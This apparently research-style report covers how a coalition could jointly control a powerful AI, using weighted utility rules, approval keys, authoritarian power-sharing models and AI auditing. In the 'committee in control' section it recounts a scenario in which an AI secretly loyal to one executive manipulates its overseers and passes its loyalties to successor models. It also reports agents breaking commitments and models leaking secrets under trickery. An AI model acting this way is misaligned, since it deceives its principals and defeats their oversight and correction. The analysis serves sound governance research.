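AI delegates could also make members seem more united than they are. Low and colleagues found that agents wrote more similar opinions when they relied on what they already knew about their users than when they interviewed the users on the topic first. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Users seldom corrected their agents, and only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one.

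## Building one AI that serves several members

Once the members have struck a bargain, their AI will have to apply it to situations they never discussed. The goals they all share would give it little guidance, because the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more people join (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026). Even with three members, those goals would not cover anything they disagree about, so the AI needs a rule for weighing one member's wishes against another's.

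### A weighted sum of the members' wishes

The best-known rule goes back to the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi was writing about what is good for a society, but the mathematics also applies to a machine with several owners. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the conditions. Each member must judge gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The AI must do the same. It must also respect unanimity: if at least one member prefers option 1 and nobody prefers option 2, the AI has to rank option 1 higher, and if every member is indifferent, so is the AI. Any AI that meets these conditions ranks options by a weighted sum,

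W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is the positive weight on it, and so on for all n members.

The theorem does not fix the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying one member's utilities by ten and dividing that member's weight by ten leaves the AI's decisions the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the members agree on a common scale. They could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but then a member with only mild preferences would count as much as one whose survival was at stake. In practice the weights would come from bargaining, like the division of the gains.

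A member's share can also differ greatly from their weight. Suppose the AI has 100 units to divide and both members value every unit equally. With weights of 51% and 49%, the weighted sum is largest when the first member gets all 100. The AI will divide the units between them only if extra units matter less to a member who already has many. If half the units are worth 20 to each member and all of them are worth 30, the AI will split them evenly as long as both weights are between one-third and two-thirds. Raising a member's weight from 60% to 70% would then increase that member's share from half to everything.

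The formula also leaves out fairness. Suppose two members with equal weights both want command of the same army. The expected sum is the same whether the AI picks one of them outright or tosses a coin. A member who lost the army without a toss would probably object, as the economist Peter Diamond did to Harsanyi in 1967. Diamond argued that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance.

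Philosophers still argue about whether Harsanyi's sum measures a society's well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and considers much of the dispute to be about what "well-being" means. A coalition can leave that question open because it needs a formula its members will accept, not a moral theory. But the sum includes only the members' utilities, so outsiders count only as far as some member cares about them.

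### When members expect different things

Harsanyi's result depends on the members agreeing about probabilities. If they disagree, they can all expect to do better than any fixed set of weights allows, as Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. But if they in effect bet on the color, with the robot giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

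A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would make one member better off without making another worse off, with each member judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that such a policy has to use each member's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that member. It also has to give more weight over time to the members whose predictions come true. Each member's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what the AI has observed.

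Suppose two members start with equal weights, and an event happens that one member gave a probability of 0.9 and the other gave 0.3. Multiplying each member's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing by the total, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.45/0.6 = 75% and 0.15/0.6 = 25%. If the same thing keeps happening and neither member changes their probability for it, the better forecaster soon has nearly all the weight.

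| Times it has happened | First member's weight | Second member's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

If the members were dividing something like the cake, the first member would get all of it after a single event, because 75% is above two-thirds. A member who gave a probability of zero to something that then happened would permanently lose all weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the members share the same beliefs, so their weights never change.

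These bets look better to the people making them than they really are. An even split of the cake is worth 40 in total, but giving it all to one person is worth only 30, whatever its colour. If red and green are in fact equally likely, Alice and Bob will each get 15 on average instead of 20. Mongin and Pivato call this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the parties support the same plan for contradictory reasons. Members might sensibly refuse to bet this way on who controls an army.

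Before betting, members should at least share what they know. Critch and Russell assume that the members already know one another's beliefs and still disagree, but members of a coalition may disagree only because each is keeping something secret. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, two members think that a rival's AI project is a year ahead (49%), level with theirs (2%) or a year behind (49%). One secretly learns that the rival is not behind, and the other secretly learns that it is not ahead. The first is now 96% sure that the rival is ahead, and the second is 96% sure that it is behind. If they pooled what they know, they would learn that the rival is level with them. An AI that held both secrets could work this out without revealing how either member knew. If the members trusted its forecasts more than their own, they would have little left to bet on, and fixed weights would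 be enough.

### What the experiment tested

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small AI agent that follows the weight-shifting rule. The agent moves around a simulated grid that contains two goals, one for each of its owners. The first owner believes that every move works as intended, while the second believes that the ground is slippery and each move has a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong square.

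When every move worked, the agent set off towards the second owner's goal, but after eight moves it turned towards the first owner's. Each success is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely on the first owner's view as on the second's, so eight successes multiply the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's by about six. On slippery ground, the first move went wrong. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for the second owner's goal.

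The researchers also estimated the reward the losing owner would expect at each step. On firm ground, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The bet is attractive beforehand because both sides expect to win, but afterwards the loser has a strong reason to want it cancelled.

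In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) wanted to persuade rivals to share an AI, and imagined two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful one together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may build separate systems and race each other, which would leave both with less time for safety. Bets could make sharing more attractive at the start, but they would not keep the nations together once one of them had lost a bet.

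The experiment was a demonstration on a small grid, and it did not include owners who could interfere with the agent after it started. One 2018 conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* called the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would accept it. The reviewer thought that people often choose a fair arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else, and that they may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

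### Members who misstate what they want

Even members who know exactly what they want may not tell the AI. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns what several people want by watching what they do, and acts for all of them. It draws on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which implies that almost any reasonable way of combining people's preferences will sometimes let someone gain by misrepresenting theirs. The paper also shows that, for one common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the best misrepresentation, so the group could not rely on the difficulty of the calculation to prevent it.

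If an AI simply averages two members' requests, a member can get a result closer to what they want by exaggerating. Suppose one member wants to spend 60% of the coalition's computing power on defence and the other wants to spend 20%. If both are honest, the AI spends 40%. If the first member asks for 100% instead, the average is 60%, which is what that member wanted. The other can respond by asking for 0%, which brings the average to 50%, and neither request then reflects what the member actually wants.

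Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is for the AI to learn from choices that have real consequences for the people making them. If a government claims to care most about defence but spends its own money on medical research, its spending gives evidence about its priorities that its statement did not. In a simple example with three voters and three options, the proportion of cases open to manipulation fell from one-third to one-ninth when voters cared as much about the direct effects of their own choices as about the AI's decision. But if the shared AI controls nearly everything a member cares about, that member can accept worse direct results from some choices in order to mislead it. The remedy would then be weakest for a coalition in a dominant position.

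### Who may give the AI instructions

Few members would hand everything over to a formula. Most would want to be able to give the AI orders, and the rules for doing so would have to be in its *model specification*, the document that describes how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. A joint specification could name all the members as *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf the AI acts. It would also need to specify what counts as a joint instruction and what happens when the principals disagree.

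An AI with one principal can ask that person to resolve a conflict, but when there are several principals, nobody has the authority to do so. According to *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that work for different owners, the principals must then reach an agreement, follow a rule they chose in advance or turn to an arbiter they all accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that better engineering alone cannot settle such conflicts, because somebody has to choose whose interests come first.

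The rule for handling disagreements may matter more than the list of principals. If the AI does nothing until the members agree, members who prefer the status quo win every deadlock. If it carries on with the last joint instruction, members will hesitate to approve anything they may later want to stop. An arbiter with the final word could become more powerful than any of the members. The AI Futures Project observes that current specifications are long, and vague about how to resolve conflicts, which would make it easier for one member to slip in an edit that favours them.

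Forethought recommends that specifications require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties. These rules are meant to protect the public from a coup, but members might also want them as protection from one another. Members would probably care more about the refusals than about following the law, since a coalition seeking a dominant position may not want its AI to obey the law.

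Today's models are not designed to have several principals. Chat systems usually label a message as coming from the user, without a separate label for each person. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models handled instructions from several people. Everyone had a rank, so there was a correct answer when their instructions conflicted. In one case, a chief executive tells the model to halt development of a new AI system, and an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

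Nearly all the models did worse when users' instructions conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they did not. For Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. Some models also got worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds in which some users tried to trick it. This is worrying because members might give a shared AI information that they would not give each other.

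Newer models may well do better, and a coalition could train one for this purpose. But the researchers assigned the ranks in these tests. A model that reliably obeys a chief executive over an engineer would still have no ranking to follow when two heads of government who consider themselves equals disagree. Yang and colleagues recommend checking people's permissions outside the model instead of relying on written instructions to it.

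### Approval keys

One such outside check is *multi-party authorization*, a rule that an action needs the approval of several named parties. Each member could hold a secret cryptographic key, and the computers running the AI would reject any important order without enough valid signatures. A *k-of-n* rule requires signatures from at least k of the n members, so n − k + 1 members can block an order by refusing to sign. Raising k makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely.

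Suppose each of three members has a 10% chance of signing an abusive order and a 10% chance of failing to sign a legitimate one, perhaps because of a lost key or a grudge. If they act independently, the figures are as follows.

| Rule | Members who can force an order | Members who can block an order | Abusive order goes through | Legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
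| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 nearly eliminates abuse in this example, but more than a quarter of legitimate orders then fail, which could destroy the coalition in a crisis.

But members would not really act independently. If two of them always sign together, the chance of an abusive order going through under 2-of-3 rises from 2.8% to 10%. The most likely abuse is also one that two members have a shared reason to support, such as cutting out the third and dividing the third's share. In the military junta described earlier, weak members hesitated to remove a colleague because the survivors might turn on them next. A 2-of-3 rule takes away that protection. Once the third member is gone, the AI needs signatures from both survivors, so each has a veto and both are safer than before.

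Under 3-of-3, nobody can use the AI against a fellow member without that member's signature. But any member can demand a concession in return for signing, and will be most tempted to when the others most need a decision. A lost key would stop the AI from taking any new orders. The members could store a spare, but whoever kept it would have some of the power that the rule was supposed to divide.

A sensible compromise is to use different rules for different decisions. Routine orders might need two signatures, and changes to the specification, the keys or the membership might need all three. It is harder to choose a rule for stopping the AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls a system *corrigible* if authorised people can correct it or shut it down, but a coalition has to decide how many of them must agree. If one is enough, any member can threaten to switch off the AI during a crisis, but if two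 are needed, a member whom the other two are attacking cannot stop it.

Keys also control only the orders that members sign. An AI running a large part of an economy might take millions of actions a day, so members would have to approve broad instructions and leave the details to the AI. Two members could sign the same order to "secure the border" with very different ideas of what it permits. They would then rely on the specification, or on the weights in the AI's objective, to settle what they had agreed to. Keys would also be of little help if the member who ran the data centre could bypass them.

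### A committee in control

An Oversight Committee takes control in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, and the AI Futures Project's later OpenBrain story describes a similar committee in more detail. The president creates it by executive order, with members from the government and OpenBrain. The committee makes company decisions by vote, and the chief executive loses the special access that came with running the company. After the government gives rival projects' computing power to OpenBrain, almost nobody outside the committee has comparable AI.

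This is a form of shared control, but it would not necessarily give the members equal power. The committee reports to the president. If the president can also dismiss its members, which the story does not specify, then a 3-of-5 rule, for example, may work more like a 1-of-1 rule, because every member depends on the same person. The company's representatives might be harder to replace at first because they understand the systems, but they would lose that advantage once the AI could explain itself to anyone.

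In the story, several committee members consider taking more power, either through their political authority or by shadier means. The committee holds together because the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. They feel reassured that they each have partial control, but the AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive. Even if the AI had no secret loyalty, members who relied on it for advice would be asking it to judge their complaints about how they share it. Separate advisers would help if they were capable enough to find mistakes in the shared AI's advice.

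### Who sets the goals of the next model

A group's control over its AI may not last long if somebody else controls the training of that AI's replacement. In the OpenBrain story, the company's AI does most of the work of building its successor and passes on its own loyalties, and OpenBrain goes from Agent-3 to Agent-5 in well under a year. Forethought describes the same chain in general terms, with a leader having each generation of AI systems shape the loyalties of the next. A committee that votes on every order could still lose control if it lets the existing AI train the next one.

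Joint control therefore has to cover training as well as use. The members would need to approve the new specification, the training data and the tests, and decide together whether to switch over. Most could not check this work without their own experts or AI systems, so a state with a large research programme would be in a much stronger position than one that contributed only money or chips.

The members can also renegotiate their bargain whenever they build a new model. Suppose one member's weight has fallen to 10% after two bad predictions, as in the earlier table. If the existing AI designs its successor to pursue the same weighted sum, that member's weight stays at 10%. But if all the members must approve the new model, the losing member can refuse until the others restore the old 50%. The winner should have expected this from the start, so the bet was always worth less than it seemed.

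If the coalition cannot agree, it could keep using the old model, but it might then fall behind its rivals. Letting a majority approve the new one would avoid the delay. In a coalition of three, however, two members could then leave the third out of the new specification, and the third's only protection would be their promise not to.

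## Why members cannot rely on each other's promises

A promise not to cut somebody out is worth little if the people making it would later gain by breaking it and nobody could punish them. This is a *commitment problem*, in which everyone would do better if they could believe the promise, but they can't. Companies can enforce a contract in court, but Boix and Svolik (2009) point out in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that a ruling group has no court above it, because an authority strong enough to enforce the members' bargain would also limit the power they want to keep for themselves.

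Iraq in 1968 is a typical case. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr came to power in a coup, and over the next few years he pushed out the main officers who had plotted it with him, sending one abroad as an ambassador. He no longer needed them, and they were best placed to overthrow him.

Rulers have good reason to fear their partners. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports, using figures from Svolik's 2012 book, that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military. Svolik also found that, of 303 rulers who lost power unconstitutionally, insiders removed 205 (68%). That count leaves out rulers who died in office or stepped down by the rules, so it doesn't show how likely a given ruler is to lose power.

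### How one member gains power in secret

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who shares power with a group of allies. The dictator's position gives him chances to take more than his share, perhaps by putting friends in charge of key army units. The allies have only imperfect information about what he is doing, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup.

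The allies' threat to revolt weakens over time, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the leader and his allies each start with half the power, and a revolt succeeds with a probability equal to the allies' share. A successful revolt wins back their half of 100 units, so it is worth 50, while a failed one puts them in prison, which is worth −30. Once they know the leader is cheating, they expect to end up with nothing if they don't revolt.

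| Leader's share of power | Chance that a revolt succeeds | What a revolt is worth to the allies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 55% | 45% | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 |
| 65% | 35% | −2 |

Suppose the leader gains five percentage points at a time. The allies will revolt if they catch him at 55% or 60%, but at 65% a revolt is no longer worth the risk, so he can stop hiding. He therefore needs to keep only two steps hidden. If the allies have a 40% chance of noticing each one, he will succeed 36% of the time.

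Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still credibly threaten a coup and *established* once they cannot. A contested dictatorship that becomes established can end in one-man rule, even though the allies would have fought to prevent it if they had seen it coming.

Secrecy also hurts leaders who keep their word. In Boix and Svolik's model, the government sometimes has nothing to hand out because of an economic or political crisis. Allies who receive nothing can't easily tell whether there is a crisis or the leader has kept their share. Since it might be too late to act by the time they have proof, they may revolt against a leader who has done nothing wrong.

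Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. Other insiders can usually see a purge happening, and some of them help with it.

### Which groups hold together without trust

The military junta described at the start of this report follows the same rules as a model in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*. Nothing is secret in the model, and any subgroup that has more power than the rest combined can eliminate them. The survivors then divide the spoils in proportion to their power, but they cannot credibly promise one another that the eliminations will stop.

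When the members are almost equally powerful, whether the group holds together depends on how many there are. Two people never have exactly the same power, so the slightly stronger one removes the other. Among three, any two could remove the third, but the weaker of those two refuses because he would be next. A group of three is therefore stable. In a group of four, three members can remove the fourth, knowing that they will be safe from one another afterwards. A group of five shrinks to three in the same way, and so does a group of six, since one half will be slightly stronger than the other.

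A group of seven holds together. Three members are too weak to remove the other four. Four, five or six members could remove the rest, but their smaller group would later shrink to three, so the members who would lose their places in that second purge refuse to join the first.

The same reasoning applies to groups of any size. If k is a stable size, any larger group of up to 2k members contains k who can remove the rest, so the next stable size is 2k + 1. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A group of ten contains seven who can remove the other three and raise their own shares from 10% to about 14%. The seven can do this without being loyal to each other, as long as they know that none of them could safely start another purge.

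Requiring a bigger majority doesn't necessarily protect anyone. Suppose a subgroup needs 60% of the group's power to remove the others. Two equal members are safe from each other, since each has only 50%. But this makes a group of three equal members unstable, because any two of them have 67% and can remove the third without fearing each other. The 2-of-3 signature rule from the previous section has the same flaw.

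When members have unequal power, the strongest can be in danger. Gehlbach and colleagues give an example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weakest have 12 between them, enough to remove the strongest, and they are safe together afterwards because no one of them outweighs the other two. Adding a fifth member with a power of 20 makes the group stable, because the three weakest can no longer win on their own, and anyone who helped the new member remove the one with 10 would then be at the new member's mercy. A coalition can therefore depend on a member whom all the others fear. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet leadership was similar, with Stalin as the member with 20 and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, as the one with 10. After Stalin died in 1953, the others got rid of Beria.

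The exact numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously. Acemoglu and colleagues' inference that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones comes from their model, not from a count of real juntas. In the model, purges also cause no losses. If removing three members out of ten destroyed more than 30% of the spoils, the seven survivors would each end up with less than before and have no reason to do it. Real power is also hard to measure, so a member who seems to hold 51% of it may not want to risk his life on that estimate.

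Distrust can keep a group together in the model where members can see each other's strength, because they fear the next purge. But if one member can grow stronger in secret, as in the other model, fear of acting too late can break the group up.

### Why a leader may want partners who can remove him

A leader who is completely free to cheat will find it hard to recruit anyone. Myerson (2008) shows in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader can be better off giving his supporters the means to overthrow him.

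In this model, a ruler collects a steady income but has to fight off challengers who turn up at random. He needs captains to fight for him, and his chances improve with each one, but he can reward them only after he has won. In one example, ruling brings in 90 units a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains. A captain will fight only if he expects 2.5 units a year afterwards, so the ruler must pay out 75 units a year, which leaves him 15.

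Keeping this promise is worth 100 to the ruler, after accounting for the risk of losing a later battle and the lower value of later income. If he stops paying, his expected income is worth 360, because he can keep all 90 units until the next challenger arrives and defeats him.

| What the captains can do if he cheats | Value of paying them | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fight in the next battle | 100 | 360 |
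| Depose him immediately | 100 | 0 |

If the captains can only refuse to fight next time, the ruler will cheat. They know this in advance, so none of them joins him and he never comes to power. If they can depose him immediately, they can believe his promise. Before his first battle, he then has an even chance of winning something worth 100, so his prospects are worth 50. Without captains his prospects are worth nothing, so their power to overthrow him is worth 50 to him.

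The threat works only if the captains find out when the ruler has cheated one of them, and all of them react. Myerson thinks this is an important reason why kings kept courts, where a courtier's unexplained absence could warn the others that something was wrong. The captains also have to control recruitment, because a ruler who could freely hire replacements would have no reason to pay the people who had already served him.

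A coalition of equals also recruits fewer people than a single ruler does, because it has to offer every newcomer a full share, while a ruler can offer a new captain just enough to make him fight. In Myerson's example, single rulers settle on 30 captains each, while groups of equals settle on 18. The gap widens as challenges become less frequent. If challenges came less than once every 20 years, the equals would always want their group to be smaller than its rivals, so they would not settle on any size above zero.

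Stalin is a problem for the theory, since he killed many of his own supporters and stayed in power. Myerson treats such tyrants as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. That may be true, but people who join an AI coalition could also misjudge each other.

Boix and Svolik doubt that a shared understanding among supporters is enough when the stakes are so high, and think the balance of power matters more. In their model, an ally's choice depends on what the leader gives him (b), what a challenger offers (θ), and the punishment for joining a failed revolt (r). A revolt succeeds if more than a fraction ρ of the allies join. An undecided ally has no idea how many others will join, so he puts the chance of failure at ρ. Staying loyal is then worth ρb to him and rebelling is worth θ − ρr, so he rebels if θ is greater than ρ(b + r).

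Suppose a rebellion needs half the allies to succeed, the leader pays 20, and the punishment is 40. The allies will rebel if a challenger offers more than 30, or more than 20 if the leader stops paying. A challenger who offers 25 can therefore bring down the leader only if the leader has stopped paying. Now suppose the leader grows so strong that a rebellion needs 90% of the allies. The thresholds rise to 54 if the leader pays and 36 if not. An offer of 25 is too low in either case, so the leader can safely cheat, and the council no longer protects anyone even if it still meets every week.

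### Whether sharing power keeps rulers in office

Dictatorships with strong institutions tend to last longer. Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that single-party regimes had lasted about 23 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and military regimes about 9. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, offers an explanation. A ruling party can make a dictator's promises believable if it really controls who gets political posts and people expect it to last a long time. Ambitious officials can then wait for promotion instead of plotting, which makes the dictator safer.

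Boix and Svolik tested their account with statistics on dictators' time in office and with histories of Mexico and the Soviet Union. They found that leaders who governed through institutions stayed in power longer and that economic downturns threatened them less. They also found that legislatures appeared and disappeared as they had predicted, using a country's dependence on a few exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for shifts in power between rulers and allies. These measures are indirect, however, and the end of the Cold War changed many other things too.

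It is hard to tell whether institutions make regimes stable. Gehlbach and colleagues warn that rulers choose their institutions with the consequences in mind, so rulers who have a given institution differ from those who don't. If a dictator creates a council because his allies are strong, and their strength keeps the regime stable, the council will wrongly appear to be the cause.

*Constraining Dictatorship* (Meng 2020) addresses part of this problem by accounting for how strong leaders are when they enter office. Leaders who start out weak are more likely to build institutions, and among these leaders, the ones who build them do better. This is fairer than comparing all dictators, but weak leaders who build institutions may also be more skilful, or have more reasonable allies, than those who don't.

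Having a party or a legislature is weak evidence that a dictator shares power, because most dictatorships have them. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, report that 68% of authoritarian regimes had a ruling party, both during the Cold War and after it, and that the share with a legislature rose from 78% to 92%. They argue that a deal counts as power sharing only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. Otherwise he is only handing out benefits. Saudi citizens get well-paid government jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to enforce the bargain. Meng and colleagues put selectorate theory's payments to supporters in the same category, because a supporter who accepts money this year gains no power to stop the ruler from dropping him next year.

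Meng's earlier article *Accessing the State* argues that institutions restrain a leader only when they turn particular people into plausible challengers. A defence minister with his own budget and following can resist the leader in ways an adviser cannot.

A partner with enough power to defend his share can also stage a coup and seize everyone else's, so Meng and colleagues conclude that sharing power may either lengthen or shorten a leader's rule. A leader will share power only if the partner could punish him for refusing, would not turn on him if he agreed, and would leave him better off as a partner than as an enemy. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how dictators can instead give jobs that require competence to loyal people who may lack it. An AI coalition might similarly keep its best researchers away from its most powerful systems.

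### What AI would change

None of these models or datasets considers AI, so everything from here on is inference.

AI could shift the balance of power between members much faster than changes in armies or tax revenues do. In the example of the leader who gains power in small steps, his allies have two chances to catch him while a revolt is still worthwhile. If a new model took him straight from 50% to 65%, they would have none. In a group of three equals, a member that more than doubles its power outweighs the other two combined. If it gained 10% a week on them, it would pass that point in the eighth week, so partners who met every three months might not find out until it already outweighed them both.

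Members who expect a leader to become too strong to challenge have a reason to strike first, even if he has never cheated. Suppose the allies know that the leader's new model will be ready next month. A revolt is worth 10 to them today but will be worth −2 next month. The leader may sincerely intend to go on sharing, but once he has the model, nothing will oblige him to. He could offer to delay the model or give them access to it, but this would reassure them only if they could check that he had done so. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) finds a similar problem in a model of a ruler and an opposition. Unless there is a low limit on how much power the ruler can ever grab, each side's suspicion of the other becomes self-fulfilling and they cannot share power. Advanced AI would probably raise that limit a great deal.

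The members may also stop needing each other. Myerson's argument assumes that new challengers keep appearing and that the ruler needs willing people to fight them. Both conditions may hold while a coalition is racing its rivals, but challengers would be rare once it was dominant, and AI could do the captains' work. In Myerson's example, suppose challengers came once a century instead of once every five years and were no stronger than before. The pay needed to keep 30 captains willing to fight would fall from 83% of the ruler's income to 20%. If AI systems could fight instead, the ruler would not have to pay captains at all.

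A coalition may therefore be in most danger just after it has won. Members would want protection before then, and it would have to be something the strongest member could not take back or work around, such as separate command of part of the armed forces. A seat on a committee would not be enough if the AI systems guarding the committee took orders from one person. But anyone with protection this strong could also use it to threaten the others, the same problem dictators face with strong defence ministers.

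Better information looks like the most promising change. If AI monitoring raised the allies' chance of noticing each of the leader's steps from 40% to 90%, his chance of taking two steps unnoticed would fall from 36% to 1%. Honest leaders would also benefit, because they could show that a shortfall was real. But the member who ran the monitoring could use it to identify others who were discussing a revolt and arrest them before they acted.

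Even monitoring that everyone trusted could break up some coalitions. A member who thinks he is slightly stronger than his only partner may hesitate to attack because he could be wrong. Exact figures on each member's strength would remove that doubt. On Acemoglu and colleagues' assumptions, groups of three or seven near-equals would be safe with such figures, but in a group of four, three members would learn that they could get rid of the fourth.

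## Using AI to monitor and enforce the bargain

Members of a ruling group cannot rely on one another's promises, partly because there is no court above the group. AI might do some of a court's work by checking whether members are keeping the deal, settling disputes and imposing penalties. It could also make promises easier to believe if members acted through AI delegates whose decision rules the others could read. So far the evidence consists of designs, mathematical proofs and small experiments, none involving people who share real power.

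### Confidential monitoring

Members would want to know whether one of them was secretly training a stronger model. But few would let a partner's inspectors into their data centres, where the inspectors might also copy models or learn military secrets. In its sketches of coordination tools, Forethought describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together. They agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether either has trained a model above a certain size. The auditor reads all of the inspected organisation's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then writes a report for both sides, noting how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, it deletes the data. A coalition could have the auditor report only breaches.

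An auditor that sees only what a member hands over can miss a project that the member kept out of its records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to get harder-to-fake evidence of how somebody is using thousands of AI chips. Security features inside the chips could log their activity. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, or measure physical signs of use such as power consumption. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

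Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. For each piece of data, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspector keeps the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

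Random checks work well even when traffic is huge. If an operator misreports a fraction f of its records, k checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1−f)^k. If it misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection.

False alarms could be as damaging as missed breaches. If an auditor inspected three honest members every day and 1% of its inspections led to a false accusation, it would make about 11 false accusations a year, and any of them could start a fight. Forethought accepts that the most useful versions would need to be very reliable, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. The gateway device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in only a few months. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. Baker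 and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done.

### Arbitration with automatic penalties

Once an auditor reports a breach, an arbitrator has to decide what happens next. In Forethought's design, the arbitrator is an AI that reads the contract before anyone signs it, and the parties confirm that it understands the terms. In a dispute, it collects documents and activity logs, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable points of view, and explains its ruling. If the parties have placed money with a neutral holder, the system can pay out or keep the deposit automatically. The arbitrator also adds a small penalty for evidence that is very likely fake. A party that disagrees with the ruling can pay for a more thorough review, or pay more to involve human auditors.

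The less likely a breach is to be punished, the larger the deposit has to be. Suppose a member would gain 40 units by breaking the deal, and would keep them even if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the deposit, multiplied by the chance of losing it, is more than 40.

| Chance that a breach leads to a penalty | Deposit needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 44 |
| 50% | More than 80 |
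| 10% | More than 400 |

The threat of losing a deposit deters breaches with limited gains, such as using more than one's share of the computing power. It would not stop a member who expected to overpower everyone else, because that member could take the deposit back. The coalition would have to prevent such a breach, perhaps with chips that block forbidden work. It could also threaten to cut a cheat off from the shared AI, but a wrong ruling would leave an honest member defenceless.

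Experiments suggest that enforceable agreements can greatly increase cooperation, at least between AI agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Without any help, the models achieved only about 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. They achieved 80% when they proposed contracts that attached payments to particular actions, voted on which one to use, and could then choose whether to accept it. They achieved about 70% when handing decisions to a mediator whose rules everyone knew, and 59% when playing repeatedly with the same partner. When they played new partners whose records they could see, they achieved only 23% to 32%.

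But the experiment's software guaranteed that every payment would be made, which a ruling coalition cannot assume. AI agents often break commitments when they can. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in one game about contributing to a common fund, GPT-based agents broke 97% of their commitments in the first round but only 5% in the tenth. Llama-based agents broke 88% on average and barely improved.

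Forethought thinks that current language models can already do basic versions of the arbitrator's work, including explaining rulings. However, their judgement may not be good enough for important cases, and they cannot yet deal with conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world. Nobody can yet verify such a system's neutrality to the standard that arbitration would require. Rulings also have no force unless courts recognise them or the contract carries them out automatically, and a coalition that no court can control would have only automatic enforcement available.

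### Delegates whose rules others can read

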